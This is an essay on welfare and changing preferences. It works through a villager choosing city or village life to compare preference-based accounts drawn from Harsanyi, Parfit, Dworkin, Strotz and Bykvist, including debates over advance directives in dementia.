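# Changing preferences and welfare: whose judgement should count when tastes shift

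## The problem: judging a life when the measure changes

In economics and moral philosophy, a person's welfare is how well her life goes for her. On the widely used preference-satisfaction view, her life goes better the more fully it gives her what she prefers, and one situation is better for her than another if she prefers it. This view has a problem when her preferences change. People who move, marry, take up a trade or grow old often come to rank their options differently, so one life can be better than another by a person's earlier preferences and worse by her later ones.

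### Why economists measure welfare by preferences

Some philosophers reject the preference view and hold that welfare consists in states of mind such as pleasure. Others hold that it consists in goods like health and friendship, which benefit a person whether or not she wants them. Hédoin (2015), in *Normative Economics and Paternalism*, classes these accounts as substantive and the preference view as formal, because it tells us to find out what is good for someone by looking at what she prefers, without specifying what that is.

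Arthur Pigou, an early welfare economist, believed that ultimate value lies in states of mind. He turned to desires because money could measure states of mind only through them. His successors dropped the states of mind and came to treat preference satisfaction as welfare itself, according to *Desire-fulfillment theory*, a chapter in Guy Fletcher's handbook on the philosophy of well-being. In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi stated the mature doctrine as a principle of preference autonomy, which holds that in judging what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

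Hédoin finds several arguments behind the doctrine, which economists have not always kept apart. One is that a person may know better than anyone else what is good for her. Another is that satisfying her preferences may usually serve her interests in practice, whatever the reason. A third is that it may be morally best to leave her free to decide, which economists call consumer sovereignty. The first two are empirical claims and can be false. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) point out that preferences are not always self-interested and that false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. On their view, preferences are at best evidence of welfare. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* supports the stronger claim that satisfying a person's informed preferences constitutes her welfare. Changing tastes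 are a problem for both views. If preferences are evidence of welfare, a person's earlier and later preferences give conflicting evidence. The problem is worse for the stronger claim, because if satisfying preferences constitutes welfare, there is no further fact about her welfare that could settle the conflict.

This problem does not arise if a person has one lasting set of preferences, as welfare economics has traditionally assumed. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, the economist von Weizsäcker (2013) thinks economists kept this assumption because they wanted to judge an economy by the preferences of the people in it, without importing anyone else's view of what is worth having. They saw no way to do this if the economy shaped those preferences, since the standard would then depend on the thing it was used to judge.

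They offered other defences too. Milton Friedman, in a passage quoted in Albert and Hahnel's *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, described a division of labour in which psychologists study how wants form and economists trace what follows from given wants. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), Stigler and Becker went further and supposed that everyone has the same unchanging tastes. On their account, someone who drops last decade's fashions still wants social distinction, as she always did, but now gets it from different clothes. With enough ingenuity, one can redescribe almost any change of taste this way, though the hidden constant wants may be as ad hoc as the changes they replace.

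There is also a simpler reason to want tastes to stay the same. Hédoin imagines someone who picks x over y when those are the only options, but picks y once a third option is available. Nobody can tell from her choices whether x or y is better for her. The same problem arises when tastes change over time, except that the choice depends on the date instead of on whether there is a third option.

### Change, update and new circumstances

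A switch in behaviour need not be a change of preference. Take a woman who used to order fish and now orders steak. Perhaps the price of fish has doubled. Then her circumstances have changed, and she would go back to fish if she could afford it. Or perhaps she had never eaten steak, tried it once and found that she liked it better. That is a preference update: she has learned more about preferences she already had. But suppose she had eaten both for years and liked fish more, and then after a decade in cattle country came to like steak more. This is preference change in the strict sense. She ranks the options differently, and not merely because she learned new facts or discovered what she already preferred. Someone who saw only her orders could not tell the cases apart. (The computer scientist Stuart Russell relies on the distinction between change and update when he asks which preferences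 an AI system should serve.)

Learning a fact can also cause a true change in preference. A sociable man may lose his taste for company after hearing of a death, but he has not learned from the news that he never really wanted company.

Some genuine changes in preference don't make welfare harder to judge. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, the philosopher Voorhoeve describes a hedonist who plans a birthday dinner in a fish restaurant but, when the day comes, would rather go to a steak house. Both before and after the change, she ranks everything by the pleasure it gives her, so the better dinner for her is still the one she would enjoy more, given her tastes at the time. Cases are harder when a person's fundamental values change too. Voorhoeve gives the example of Paul, a struggling artist who thinks a life devoted to art is superior and would not want a banker's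 outlook even if it came with a banker's success. If he nonetheless drifted into banking and adopted its values, he would judge himself better off.

### The village and the city

A villager, for example, can stay where she is or move to a city. If she stays, she will keep her present tastes, but if she moves, city life will in time give her different ones. By her village tastes, a year in the village is worth 7 and a year in the city is worth 3. By the tastes she would acquire in the city, a year in the village is worth 4 and a year in the city is worth 9.

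| | A year in the village | A year in the city |
|---|---|---|
| By village tastes | 7 | 3 |
| By city tastes | 4 | 9 |

Each row is a perspective, a set of tastes held at some time, from which one judges a life or an option. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, uses similar grids for whole lives. One of his cases has the same structure as the villager's. An academic would come to prefer philosophy if he took a post in Oxford, and folk fiddling if he moved to Sweden to play for a living. In another case the pattern is reversed, and a person would prefer to be single if married and married if single.

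In both rows of the villager's table, the place that produced the tastes scores higher. An adviser who consults only the tastes held before a move will therefore advise against moving in either direction. Von Weizsäcker, who shows the same pattern with two baskets of goods, doubts that "stay put, wherever you are" can be the right motto for economic policy, since it would rule out reform. If the adviser consults only the tastes held after a move, both moves count as improvements. Once settled in the city, the villager would put it ahead by 9 to 4, and a city dweller who settled in the village would put the village ahead by 7 to 3. By this standard, a government could keep improving people's lives by moving them back and forth. Hédoin, following the economist Tyler Cowen, notes that the difficulty is most acute when the policy being assessed itself changes the preferences.

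### What the numbers mean

In the table, the villager at home gets 7 and the city dweller at home gets 9. Concluding from these scores that the city is better requires an assumption that is not in the table.

Economists represent preferences by a utility function, a rule that gives a higher number to whatever a person ranks higher. Utility is ordinal if only the order of the numbers means anything, in which case the village row could as well read 100 and 99. Utility is cardinal if the relative sizes of the gaps mean something too. The usual way to give them a meaning is through gambles. Add a market town to the villager's options and suppose that by village tastes it is worth 6. This means that she would be indifferent between a year in the town for certain and a gamble with probability p of the village and 1 − p of the city, where

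7p + 3(1 − p) = 6,

so that p = 3/4. Now double all the numbers in her row, to 14 for the village, 12 for the town and 6 for the city. The equation becomes 14p + 6(1 − p) = 12, and p is again 3/4. Her preferences are exactly what they were. In general one can replace a cardinal utility u by au + b, with any positive a and any b, and still represent the same preferences. The zero and the unit are free choices, like those of a temperature scale.

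That freedom applies to each row separately. If we double the village row and leave the city row unchanged, the comparison between the villager at home and the city dweller at home becomes 14 to 9, in favour of the village. Adding 3 to the village row also reverses the result, at 10 to 9. We could instead compare strengths of preference. The villager prefers the village by 4 units, and the city dweller prefers the city by 5. Adding a constant to a row doesn't change these gaps, but doubling the village row changes them to 8 and 5. So comparing levels requires a common zero and a common unit, while comparing gaps requires only a common unit. Voorhoeve fixes each scale by setting the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0, which is another convention. With only the village and the city to rank, it gives 1 and 0 in one row and 0 and 1 in the other, so the result is a tie.

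The 7 and the 9 share a unit only if we assume comparability, which means that one can rank or measure satisfaction under one set of tastes against satisfaction under another. Economists face the same difficulty when they compare two people. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) examines a line of reply that goes back to a 1953 article by Harsanyi.

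Bykvist thinks that some comparisons are easy. In his grids, a positive number stands for a life the person favours, a negative number for one she disfavours, and zero for indifference. If she would love the city once there and would loathe the village had she stayed, the city is better for her, even without a common unit for comparing the two attitudes. The villager's case is harder if she would favour either life while living it.

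A meaningful zero also creates a puzzle. If the village row were changed to 0 for the village and −2 for the city, and the city row to 8 for the village and 6 for the city, the village would rank higher by both sets of tastes. It seems, then, that the village must be better for her. Yet if she lived in the village she would be indifferent to her life, while in the city she would favour it, which suggests that only the city life is good for her. Bykvist accepts this second conclusion and denies that a life must be better for someone if she would prefer it whichever life she led.

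### Which life is better, and who may act on the answer

Even if someone showed that the city would be better for the villager, it would not follow that her son may sell the house she lives in without her consent, or that the government may clear the village. Ranking the lives she could lead by welfare does not settle who may choose between them. Overriding or steering a person's choice for her own good is paternalism, which needs a separate justification.

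In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, a comment on von Weizsäcker's theory, Vanberg warns that an economist who ranks one option as truly better than another has a ready excuse for imposing it on someone who still prefers the other, as when a parent forces a child to play the piano. He contrasts "utility individualism", which is concerned with a person's true interests, with "choice individualism", which is concerned with her freedom to choose. Choice individualism does not require a single correct ranking, and it protects a person from interference. But she must still decide for herself, and she may well want to know which life would be better for her.

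Hédoin doubts that welfare economics can settle disputes about paternalism. He argues that autonomy belongs to persons, and that economists' methods for handling shifting preferences lose sight of the person. He would justify paternalism, if it can be justified, by reasonable people's willingness to consent to a common rule that may override their preferences. Someone can also have the authority to act without judging welfare. For example, a council is entitled to decide whether to keep a village school open, even if nobody knows which life is better for the children whose tastes the decision will shape.

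### The answers on offer

The simplest ways to decide which life is better use one row of the table, judging both lives by the tastes the person had before the choice, has now, or ends up with. Bykvist judges each life by the attitude she would have towards it while living it, and compares the results. Harsanyi looked for a common scale on which the 7 and the 9 could be compared. Another approach gives each past and future self a weight. Von Weizsäcker asks whether a series of steps, each an improvement by the tastes held at that step, leads from one life to the other. Jon Elster looks at how a preference came about. In *Sour grapes*, he asks why satisfied wants should be the criterion when the process that shapes them may pre-empt the choice. Others want a standard outside the table, such as what the person would prefer if fully informed, which preferences she wants to have, or, as Voorhoeve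 suggests, a list of goods that people with very different values can recognise.

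## Letting one time decide: before, now or afterwards

The villager could judge both lives by her tastes at a single time, either before the move, whenever the question comes up, or after she has settled. On the day she decides, the first two times are the same. She has only ever had village tastes, and by those the village wins by 7 to 3. The two times differ if she moves anyway, acquires city tastes over ten years and then wonders whether to go back. By her earlier tastes she should return, again by 7 to 3, while by her present tastes she should stay, by 9 to 4. Her later tastes are harder to use on either day, because they depend on where she decides to live.

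### Ulysses and the Russian nobleman

Tastes a person has lost can still count, odd as this may seem. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ordered them to tighten the ropes if he begged them to let him go. This is an example of self-binding, in which a person closes off an option in advance because she expects to choose badly later. When Ulysses begs, his crew should obey the earlier order, and few people would disagree.

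That does not show that earlier wishes outrank later ones. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, compares Ulysses with a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, however hard he begs. Addiction clouds the smoker's later judgement and extraordinary temptation clouds Ulysses's, which is reason enough to ignore their begging. If Ulysses had been drunk when he gave the order and sober when he withdrew it, the crew should have followed his later wish.

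Parfit therefore constructed a case, known as the Russian nobleman, in which nothing impairs anyone's judgement. A young man in nineteenth-century Russia expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

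Normally, the person who received a promise can waive it. The husband is of sound mind, so his wife can think she is still bound only if he is, in some sense, not the man she made the promise to. This makes sense on what Parfit calls the Complex View of personal identity, which holds that a person's survival over time consists in bodily and psychological continuity. Memories, intentions and character traits link the parts of a life, and the links can be strong or weak. Similarly, historians can speak of one England throughout, or of a medieval England and a post-imperial one, and once they have described the links between the two, there is no further fact to discover. The wife may find it more accurate to say that a later self has replaced the young man she married. If so, nobody is left who can release her, just as nobody can release her from a promise she made to a man, now dead, to help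 his children.

*Parfit and the Russians* argues that this reasoning counts against the young man. If one self cannot commit another, the young socialist had no right to sign away an inheritance that belongs to his later self, the middle-aged landowner. Parfit himself grants that someone who promises on behalf of "all my later selves" plausibly binds only his present self. If the socialist and the landowner are instead the same man, he can release his wife from her promise.

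I think one can defend the earlier self better without dividing the man in two.

Bykvist distinguishes wants that apply only while the person still has them from wants that apply even after she loses them. The villager may want quiet only for as long as she likes it. Her low score for the city is then no objection to a city life in which she no longer misses the quiet. But she may also believe that people ought to work the land their parents worked, and mean this to hold even if she stops believing it. Bykvist's own example is his wish to be honest in future, which covers a future in which he has become dishonest and no longer cares. An adviser who consults only present or later tastes will miss the loss of such an ideal, because only the person's earlier self, who still held it, would object to losing it.

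However, the Russian's ideals concern the peasants more than his own welfare. His wife could keep her promise and still believe that he would be better off with the land. The case is relevant to who may decide, but it doesn't settle which life is better for him.

### The contented patient

A person's advance directive can conflict with what she later wants. In the directive, she gives instructions, while competent, for her medical care once she can no longer decide for herself. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986) defends the authority of such instructions, even over a patient with dementia who now wants something else.

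Dworkin considers two reasons for respecting another person's choices. On the evidentiary view, we respect them because people usually know their own interests best. An advance directive would then carry little weight, since nobody is a good judge of her interests in circumstances she has never experienced, when her preferences will have changed. Dworkin rejects this view because we also let people act against what they believe to be their interests, as many smokers do. He prefers the integrity view, on which the point of autonomy is to let each person shape a life according to her own character and convictions. Someone with serious dementia has lost that capacity. Her carers must still act in her best interests, but the decisions she made while competent keep the authority that autonomy gives, while her present wishes no longer have it. Dworkin calls this precedent autonomy.

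Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions, which his religion forbids. If the man needs blood and pleads for it while in his right mind, Dworkin would give it to him, even if everyone were confident that he would be appalled the next day. But Dworkin would withhold it if an accident had deranged the man and he asked for blood in that state, only to be appalled once he recovered his wits. The man would regret the transfusion in both cases, so the difference must lie in whether he was capable of changing his mind when he asked. Dworkin concludes that a past decision stands unless the person revoked it while still in charge of his own life.

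He admits that this has "austere consequences". If a patient with dementia pleads for treatment that she once refused in writing, her right to autonomy requires doctors to deny it. They may have other good reasons to treat her, for instance that refusing would be inhumane, but treating her would violate her autonomy. He also limits the argument to people who made a decision about the circumstances they are now in. A family's guess at what their mother would have wanted doesn't count as an exercise of her autonomy.

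Dworkin later added an argument about welfare. In *Life's Dominion* (1993) he discusses Margo, a woman with severe dementia who could not recognise her family but seemed full of delight. He imagines that she had once signed a refusal of life-saving treatment and now has pneumonia, which doctors could easily cure but which will kill her if untreated. Bae's *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* explains that Dworkin separates experiential interests, which matter for the enjoyment they bring, from critical interests, which leave a person genuinely worse off if they go unmet. Playing golf usually serves experiential interests, and so do Margo's pleasures. Dworkin thinks that the critical interests behind her directive generally matter more, so he would let her die.

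Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law, disagrees. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she adds that people often overestimate how much illness and injury would damage their well-being, and that patients with dementia often adapt to a life very different from the one they used to value. Many will have forgotten the values behind their directive. Dresser wants families and doctors to assess how each option would affect the patient now, and to reject any that would cause pain or distress.

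The importance of the evidence about bad forecasts depends on why someone signed the directive. If Margo refused treatment because she expected to be miserable, she was wrong about the facts, and her earlier values are no reason to let her die. But she may have foreseen that she would be content and refused anyway, because she did not want her life to end that way. Then she made no mistake that Dresser could correct, and the dispute is about whether a wish about how a whole life should go can outweigh the enjoyment of the person now living it.

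Other critics argue that the present self still has some say after dementia sets in. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska asks whether the patient's earlier or present attitudes should have priority. In a passage reproduced by the Diversity Reading List, she disputes Dworkin's premises that such patients can no longer form critical interests and that they have lost the capacity for autonomy. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* holds that a directive loses authority if the patient is only weakly connected to the person who wrote it. Dworkin believes that a person survives even the most serious dementia, but concedes that he would have to give up many of his conclusions if this were false.

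Dutch judges have had to rule on such a conflict. In *On the Authority of Advance Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, Wijsbek and Nys (2022) describe a 74-year-old woman they call Mrs. Cornel. She had asked in writing for euthanasia if she could no longer live at home with her husband, though in a later version she asked for it when she herself thought the time was right. In a nursing home, she told staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. Yet when the geriatrician, Marinou Arends, asked three times whether she should help her die, Mrs. Cornel never said yes. Arends ended her life in 2016. A district court acquitted Arends in 2019, holding that a directive written by a competent person can stand in for the will she can no longer express, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 2020. Mrs. Cornel was mostly anxious, angry and desperate, so the judges did not have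 to decide about a patient as happy as Margo.

None of this supports holding the villager to the tastes she had in the village. Suppose she had signed a request for her brother to bring her home after ten years, whatever she said by then. City life has changed her tastes without impairing her judgement, so on Dworkin's own account she can revoke the request.

### What she wants now

Dworkin thinks that if the Jehovah's Witness pleads for blood while in his right mind, his plea should outweigh both the refusal he signed earlier and the horror he will feel tomorrow. Some philosophers generalise this and hold that a person's reasons for acting come from what she wants now. Wants she has lost seem to give her no reasons. A woman who longed at eight to be a trapeze artist but has lost that desire has no reason to join a circus at forty, even if her younger self would have been bitterly disappointed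 in her.

It is less clear that future wants should count for nothing until they arrive. On the self-interest theory of rationality, a person should care equally about all parts of her future. *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (Adams, 1989) explains that the theory condemns the common bias towards the near, which leads people to accept a somewhat smaller pleasure because it will come sooner. Parfit objected that the theory lets it matter whose good is at stake but not when it comes, and asked why reason should treat the two differently. Adams finds this much less persuasive than Parfit's other objections. The comparison gives some reason to doubt the theory, but one could also respond by caring more about other people.

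A person who acts on her present wants can still take her future into account. The villager may now want to be content at sixty, whatever her tastes are by then. In that case her later contentment matters to her decision, but only because she already cares about it.

Judging by present tastes leaves a woman who moves from a village to a city free to change her mind. It never requires her to act on wants she does not have, whereas judging by earlier or later tastes can. But the answer changes with the date, since the village is better for her on the day she leaves and the city is better ten years later. The rule can therefore guide each decision but cannot settle which life is better for her overall.

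### Plans that a later self will not carry out

A person who always follows her present wants may also make plans that she will not keep. The economist Robert Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, who used Ulysses' order to his crew as an epigraph, showed that this can happen even if her tastes and her information stay the same. In his model, a person at date τ values a plan at

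Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(t − τ) u[C(t), t] dt,

where C(t) is what she consumes at date t, u is the satisfaction it brings at that date, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away the date is.

Suppose she gives this year's satisfaction a weight of 1, next year's 0.6 and the following year's 0.5. She can have 10 units next year or 14 the year after. Today these are worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and 0.5 × 14 = 7, so she plans to wait. A year later, the 10 units are immediate and worth 10, while the 14 are a year off and worth 0.6 × 14 = 8.4, so she takes the 10. Strotz proved that she will keep to her plans in general only if the weights have the form λ(t) = kᵗ, shrinking by the same proportion each year. She then compares 10k with 14k² today and 10 with 14k next year, which always gives the same result.

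Strotz describes two strategies for a person who expects to abandon her plans later. She can use precommitment, removing the option to change course or attaching a penalty to it. He thought this was why people joined savings clubs that paid poor interest, and why he took his salary in twelve instalments when he could have had it in nine. Or she can use consistent planning, ruling out any plan she won't follow and choosing the best of the rest.

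The same choice arises if her tastes do change. Suppose the villager plans for ten years and values each year by her village tastes. If she stays, she gets 10 × 7 = 70. If she works in the city for three years and comes home with enough money to repair the house, each of the remaining seven years is worth 10, and she gets 3 × 3 + 7 × 10 = 79. But suppose that three years are enough to give her city tastes, by which a year in the repaired house is worth only 5 and a year in the city 9. She will then stay in the city, and by her village tastes ten years there are worth just 30. If she plans consistently, she should therefore never leave. But she can get the 79 if she can bind herself to return, say by letting her brother hold her savings until she does.

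This arrangement forces the woman home when she would rather stay in the city. Strotz saw this difficulty, and asks what to think of an irrevocable trust when its maker tries to revoke it: "At which date should sovereignty inhere in the maker?" He answers that consumer sovereignty has no meaning here, because a person over time is like an infinity of individuals. Still, he tentatively suggests trusting people's decisions about the more distant future, such as a plan, starting in a couple of years, for spreading their saving over the rest of their lives. This makes sense if the problem is impatience, which affects choices less when all the dates are far off. It does not help the villager, who prefers the village to the city however far ahead she looks.

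### The later self and her gratitude

If the villager moves at twenty-five, has city tastes by thirty and lives to eighty, she will spend five years in the city with her old tastes and fifty with her new ones. Her score of 3 for a city year reflects the old tastes, which she will soon lose. It seems reasonable to let her later self judge the life, since she will live most of it, and the other two rules ignore that later self unless the person choosing happens to care about her. The later self may also be grateful for the move. Adults often thank their parents for swimming lessons they hated as children, and "I'll be glad I did it" is a common reason for taking a hard step.

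Some of this gratitude comes from knowing more, since the city dweller has lived in both places. The villager can defer to her later self as better informed, much as she might ask a cousin who has already moved. That is a reason to correct her forecasts, and it would hold even if her tastes were never going to change.

A person also has more than one later self. In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) describes a man who achieves every goal he set himself in his youth and then, in old age, looks back on his life with disgust. If the last self decides, decades that he valued while living them count as bad because of a few years of regret. This is one reason to give every self some weight, as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes.

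A more serious objection is that approval produced by a change cannot vindicate the change. Imagine a drug that would make the villager love life in a prison cell. She would thank whoever gave it to her, and her thanks would be no evidence that she had been right to take it. In terms of probability, her approval supports the claim that the change was good only if

P(she approves | the change was good) > P(she approves | the change was bad).

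If the drug works every time, both probabilities are 1, and her approval doesn't change the odds. City life is a milder case, but if almost everyone who settles there comes to prefer it, the villager learns little from the prospect that she will too. The prospect may even make things worse. Parfit quotes a passage from Proust in which the narrator dreads losing the people he loves, and dreads even more that he will one day not grieve the loss at all.

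Defenders of the later self can reply that her approval was never meant as evidence. If welfare consists in satisfied preferences, then the city dweller's satisfaction makes her life good for her, whatever caused it. That seems right, but it shows only that her city life is worth 9 to her, not that she gained by giving up a village life worth 7 to her earlier self. The objection also applies to the earlier self, whose taste for village life came from growing up there. For this reason, Elster starts from the origin of wants instead of choosing a time.

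### When every option ends in approval, or in regret

So far the later self has been a city dweller, which assumes that the villager will move. If she stays, her later self will have village tastes. An adviser could judge by the tastes she will actually have, but then the city is better if she is going to move and the village is better if she isn't. Bykvist objects that any theory of this kind leaves a person nothing to deliberate about, because she would need to know what she was going to do before she could work out what she ought to do, and by then the matter would be settled.

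The adviser might instead recommend whichever option the villager would rank at least as high as the alternative once she had taken it. Bykvist calls such options ratifiable. The villager has two, since she will endorse the city if she moves and the village if she stays, and so does the academic choosing between Oxford and folk fiddling. If future approval is a reason to choose an option, each of them has a reason for both options and no way to decide between them.

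Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, begins from the opposite case, a person who will wish she were single if she marries and wish she were married if she does not. She will regret either choice, so neither is ratifiable, and an adviser who relies on later approval cannot recommend one. Yet one of the two lives may still be much better for her. In one such case, Bykvist has the person dislike the first life while living it (−2) and like the second while living it (6), although from within the second she would rate the first at 8. He would choose the second life despite the regret. He argues that missing a better life does not make a good one bad, and that if regret does spoil her life, her attitude to that life as a whole already reflects it.

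He concludes that how a person would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant to what she should do. For the villager, this rules out the 3 she gives the city as someone who has not settled there and the 4 she would give the village as someone who had left. That leaves the 7 she would give the village if she stayed and the 9 she would give the city if she moved. This keeps the best part of the case for the later self, because each possible later self judges only the life she would lead. In the marriage grid, the signs alone are enough to decide, since the person would dislike one life and like the other. The villager would like both, so she can follow Bykvist's advice only if she has some ground for placing the 7 and the 9 on a common scale.

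## Harsanyi: comparing satisfaction across different tastes

Harsanyi offered such a ground by holding that we can meaningfully compare how satisfied people with different tastes are, even if we often get the comparison wrong. His 1953 article in the *Review of Economic Studies*, *Welfare economics of variable tastes*, was about tastes that change. *Welfare Criteria and Changing Tastes* (1962) still found that nobody had dealt satisfactorily with the welfare of a person whose tastes have changed, and that economists knew very little about the conditions under which tastes change.

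Harsanyi set out his general method for comparing people with different tastes in a short note, also from 1953, and a longer paper from 1955. *The Homeless Observer* (2010), a history of his early work, describes his approach in those years as centred on empathetic understanding, which means learning about other people by imagining oneself in their place. The method is relevant to the villager because she and the city dweller she could become differ in much the same way as two people with different tastes.

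### An observer who could be anyone

Harsanyi's dictionary entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) begins with someone who has a Mozart concert ticket he can't use and wants to give it to the friend who would enjoy the concert most. People make such comparisons all the time, though they have direct access only to their own minds. Many economists and philosophers have concluded that the comparisons are meaningless, and Harsanyi names Lionel Robbins as an especially influential opponent.

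Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, introduce Harsanyi's method with a poor man who recommends a distribution of income that heavily favours the poor. Nobody else can tell whether he is being fair or looking after himself. This doubt would disappear if he did not know whether he was rich or poor, or anything else about himself that might sway him. Harsanyi therefore imagines an impartial observer, who ranks social arrangements as if she had an equal chance of being any member of the society.

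In a society of two, one person has village tastes, the other has city tastes, and the government must house both in the same place. The observer first describes each outcome she could face as a pair, made up of a place and the tastes she would have there. There are four pairs, one for each cell of the villager's table. When two pairs contain the same tastes, she must rank them as a person with those tastes would. Mongin and Pivato call this the principle of acceptance. Even if she hates quiet herself, she must rank the village above the city when she imagines having village tastes.

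She then treats each policy as a gamble. If the government chooses the village, she has a half chance of living there with village tastes and a half chance of living there with city tastes. She compares the gambles by expected utility, which, as *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains, is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. With n people, the value of a policy x is therefore the average

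W(x) = (1/n)[U₁(x) + … + Uₙ(x)],

where Uᵢ is the utility of person i. If we take the numbers in the table at face value, the village policy scores ½(7 + 4) = 5.5 and the city policy scores ½(3 + 9) = 6, so the observer chooses the city.

Harsanyi sketched this argument in the 1950s and stated it as a theorem only in 1977. Mongin and Pivato find his 1953 note equivocal on whether the observer should ignore her own preferences, but he suggests that she should in the 1955 paper and asserts it in the 1977 book. This matters for the villager, who will give the city 3 if she imagines living there with her own tastes. To reach the 9, she has to imagine having city tastes as well.

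But she does not need the equal chances, because she is deciding which of two people to become rather than sharing out houses between two people. She can still use Harsanyi's ranking of pairs, known as extended preferences because it covers tastes as well as circumstances. With such a ranking, she can compare living in the village with village tastes to living in the city with city tastes, even though the two scores come from different rows.

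### Fixing the exchange rate

Under the principle of acceptance, the observer adopts each row of the table in their own ranking, but the principle does not fix any row's zero or unit. We can keep the city row at 4 for the village and 9 for the city, and write the village row as 7a + b for the village and 3a + b for the city. Here a is the exchange rate, the number of city units that one village unit is worth, and b lines up the zeros. To find a and b, we need two judgements that link the rows.

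Suppose the observer finds a year in the village with village tastes exactly as good as a gamble between two lives with city tastes, in which she has a 3/5 chance of living in the city and a 2/5 chance of living in the village. Then

7a + b = (3/5)(9) + (2/5)(4) = 7.

Suppose she also finds a year in the village with city tastes, which scores 4, exactly as good as a gamble between two lives with village tastes, in which she has a 1/4 chance of the village and a 3/4 chance of the city. Then

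4 = (1/4)(7a + b) + (3/4)(3a + b) = 4a + b.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 3a = 3, so a = 1 and b = 0. For this observer, the numbers in the original table are already on the same scale, and the villager would be better off in the city, by 9 to 7.

Harsanyi points out that anyone who accepts cardinal utility and is willing to compare levels of satisfaction between people must also be willing to compare the gaps between levels. If two of a villager's situations give her the same levels of satisfaction as two of a city dweller's, the gap between the villager's two levels must equal the gap between the city dweller's. Cardinal utility already lets us measure each person's other gaps against that one, so we can compare any of the villager's gaps with any of the city dweller's. An economist who accepts only ordinal utility can compare levels without comparing gaps, as Kenneth Arrow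 did. That would be enough for the villager's choice between two whole lives, because she only needs to know which life is at the higher level.

All this takes the observer's two judgements for granted. Harsanyi thought that she should base them on psychology. In his notation, Aᵢ is the position of person i, meaning the resources available to him, and Rᵢ is a list of the psychological characteristics that explain why his utility function differs from other people's. These characteristics reflect his genes, his education and his experience of life. His utility is then

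Uᵢ(Aᵢ) = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ),

where V stands for the psychological laws that lead from a position and a set of characteristics to a level of utility. The laws are the same for everyone, so V has no subscript. The two rows of the villager's table come from putting two different lists into the same function, one for her as she is and one for her after years in the city. Because one function produces all four numbers, they have a common zero and a common unit. The villager's case should even be easier than a comparison of two strangers, since her genes and her childhood appear in both lists.

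Harsanyi admits that nobody knows what V looks like, and says the observer has to use her own very imperfect estimate. He expects significant errors from time to time, especially about people from very different cultures and backgrounds. But he denies that being easily mistaken makes a judgement meaningless. If two people disagree about which friend would enjoy the concert more, at least one of them has misjudged the friends.

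Harsanyi thinks that philosophers influenced by logical positivism have greatly exaggerated the difficulty of comparing people's satisfaction when it comes to ordinary commodities and the ordinary pleasures and calamities of life. He finds such comparisons harder for cultural activities. If a group of people claimed to take great delight in a very esoteric kind of abstract art that left him cold despite his best efforts to understand it, he might have no way to decide whether they really enjoyed it or were deceiving themselves. This does not trouble him much, because he thinks that few moral or political decisions depend on such cases.

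They are probably more common when someone is thinking about her own future tastes. The villager can make a fair guess at how noise, wages and loneliness would affect her. But if the city's 9 depends largely on music that she now finds ugly and will come to love, she is in the same position as Harsanyi was with the abstract art. She could ask people who moved before her, but she would have to decide whether to believe them.

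### Observers who disagree

Even a well-informed observer might not arrive at a unique exchange rate. Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, takes up a criticism that the economist Prasanta Pattanaik made of Harsanyi in 1968. Hammond sets the utility of never existing at zero for everyone, so that only the units remain free, but changing the units can still change the result. In the society of two, doubling the village row makes the averages ½(14 + 4) = 9 for the village and ½(6 + 9) = 7.5 for the city, and the observer now chooses the village. If we multiply the village row by a large enough number, the person with village tastes becomes a dictator, whose preferences decide every question on which he isn't indifferent. Giving the observer an equal chance of being either person does not prevent this, because it does not fix the size of each person's numbers.

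One can remove the freedom by convention, as the economist Edi Karni does by having every person's utility run from 0 to 1. This gives a definite result, but for the villager it is the same tie between the two places that Voorhoeve's scale produces, and we learn nothing about her satisfaction in either place.

Hammond's better remedy is to let the observer choose among gambles with different chances of becoming each person, instead of holding the chances equal. Her choices then show how she trades off a life with one set of tastes against a life with another. The two judgements above fixed a and b in the same way. Hammond shows that this yields a single way of comparing both levels and units.

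What it yields still depends on the observer's answers, and another observer may answer differently. She might agree about the year in the village with city tastes, so that 4a + b = 4 as before. But she might find the contented city dweller's life no better than a gamble with a 3/4 chance of the village and a 1/4 chance of the city, both with village tastes. In that case

9 = (3/4)(7a + b) + (1/4)(3a + b) = 6a + b,

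which gives a = 2.5 and b = −6. The village row becomes 11.5 and 1.5, and the villager should stay at home, by 11.5 to 9. Both observers respect the tastes in each row, and neither has made a mistake in arithmetic.

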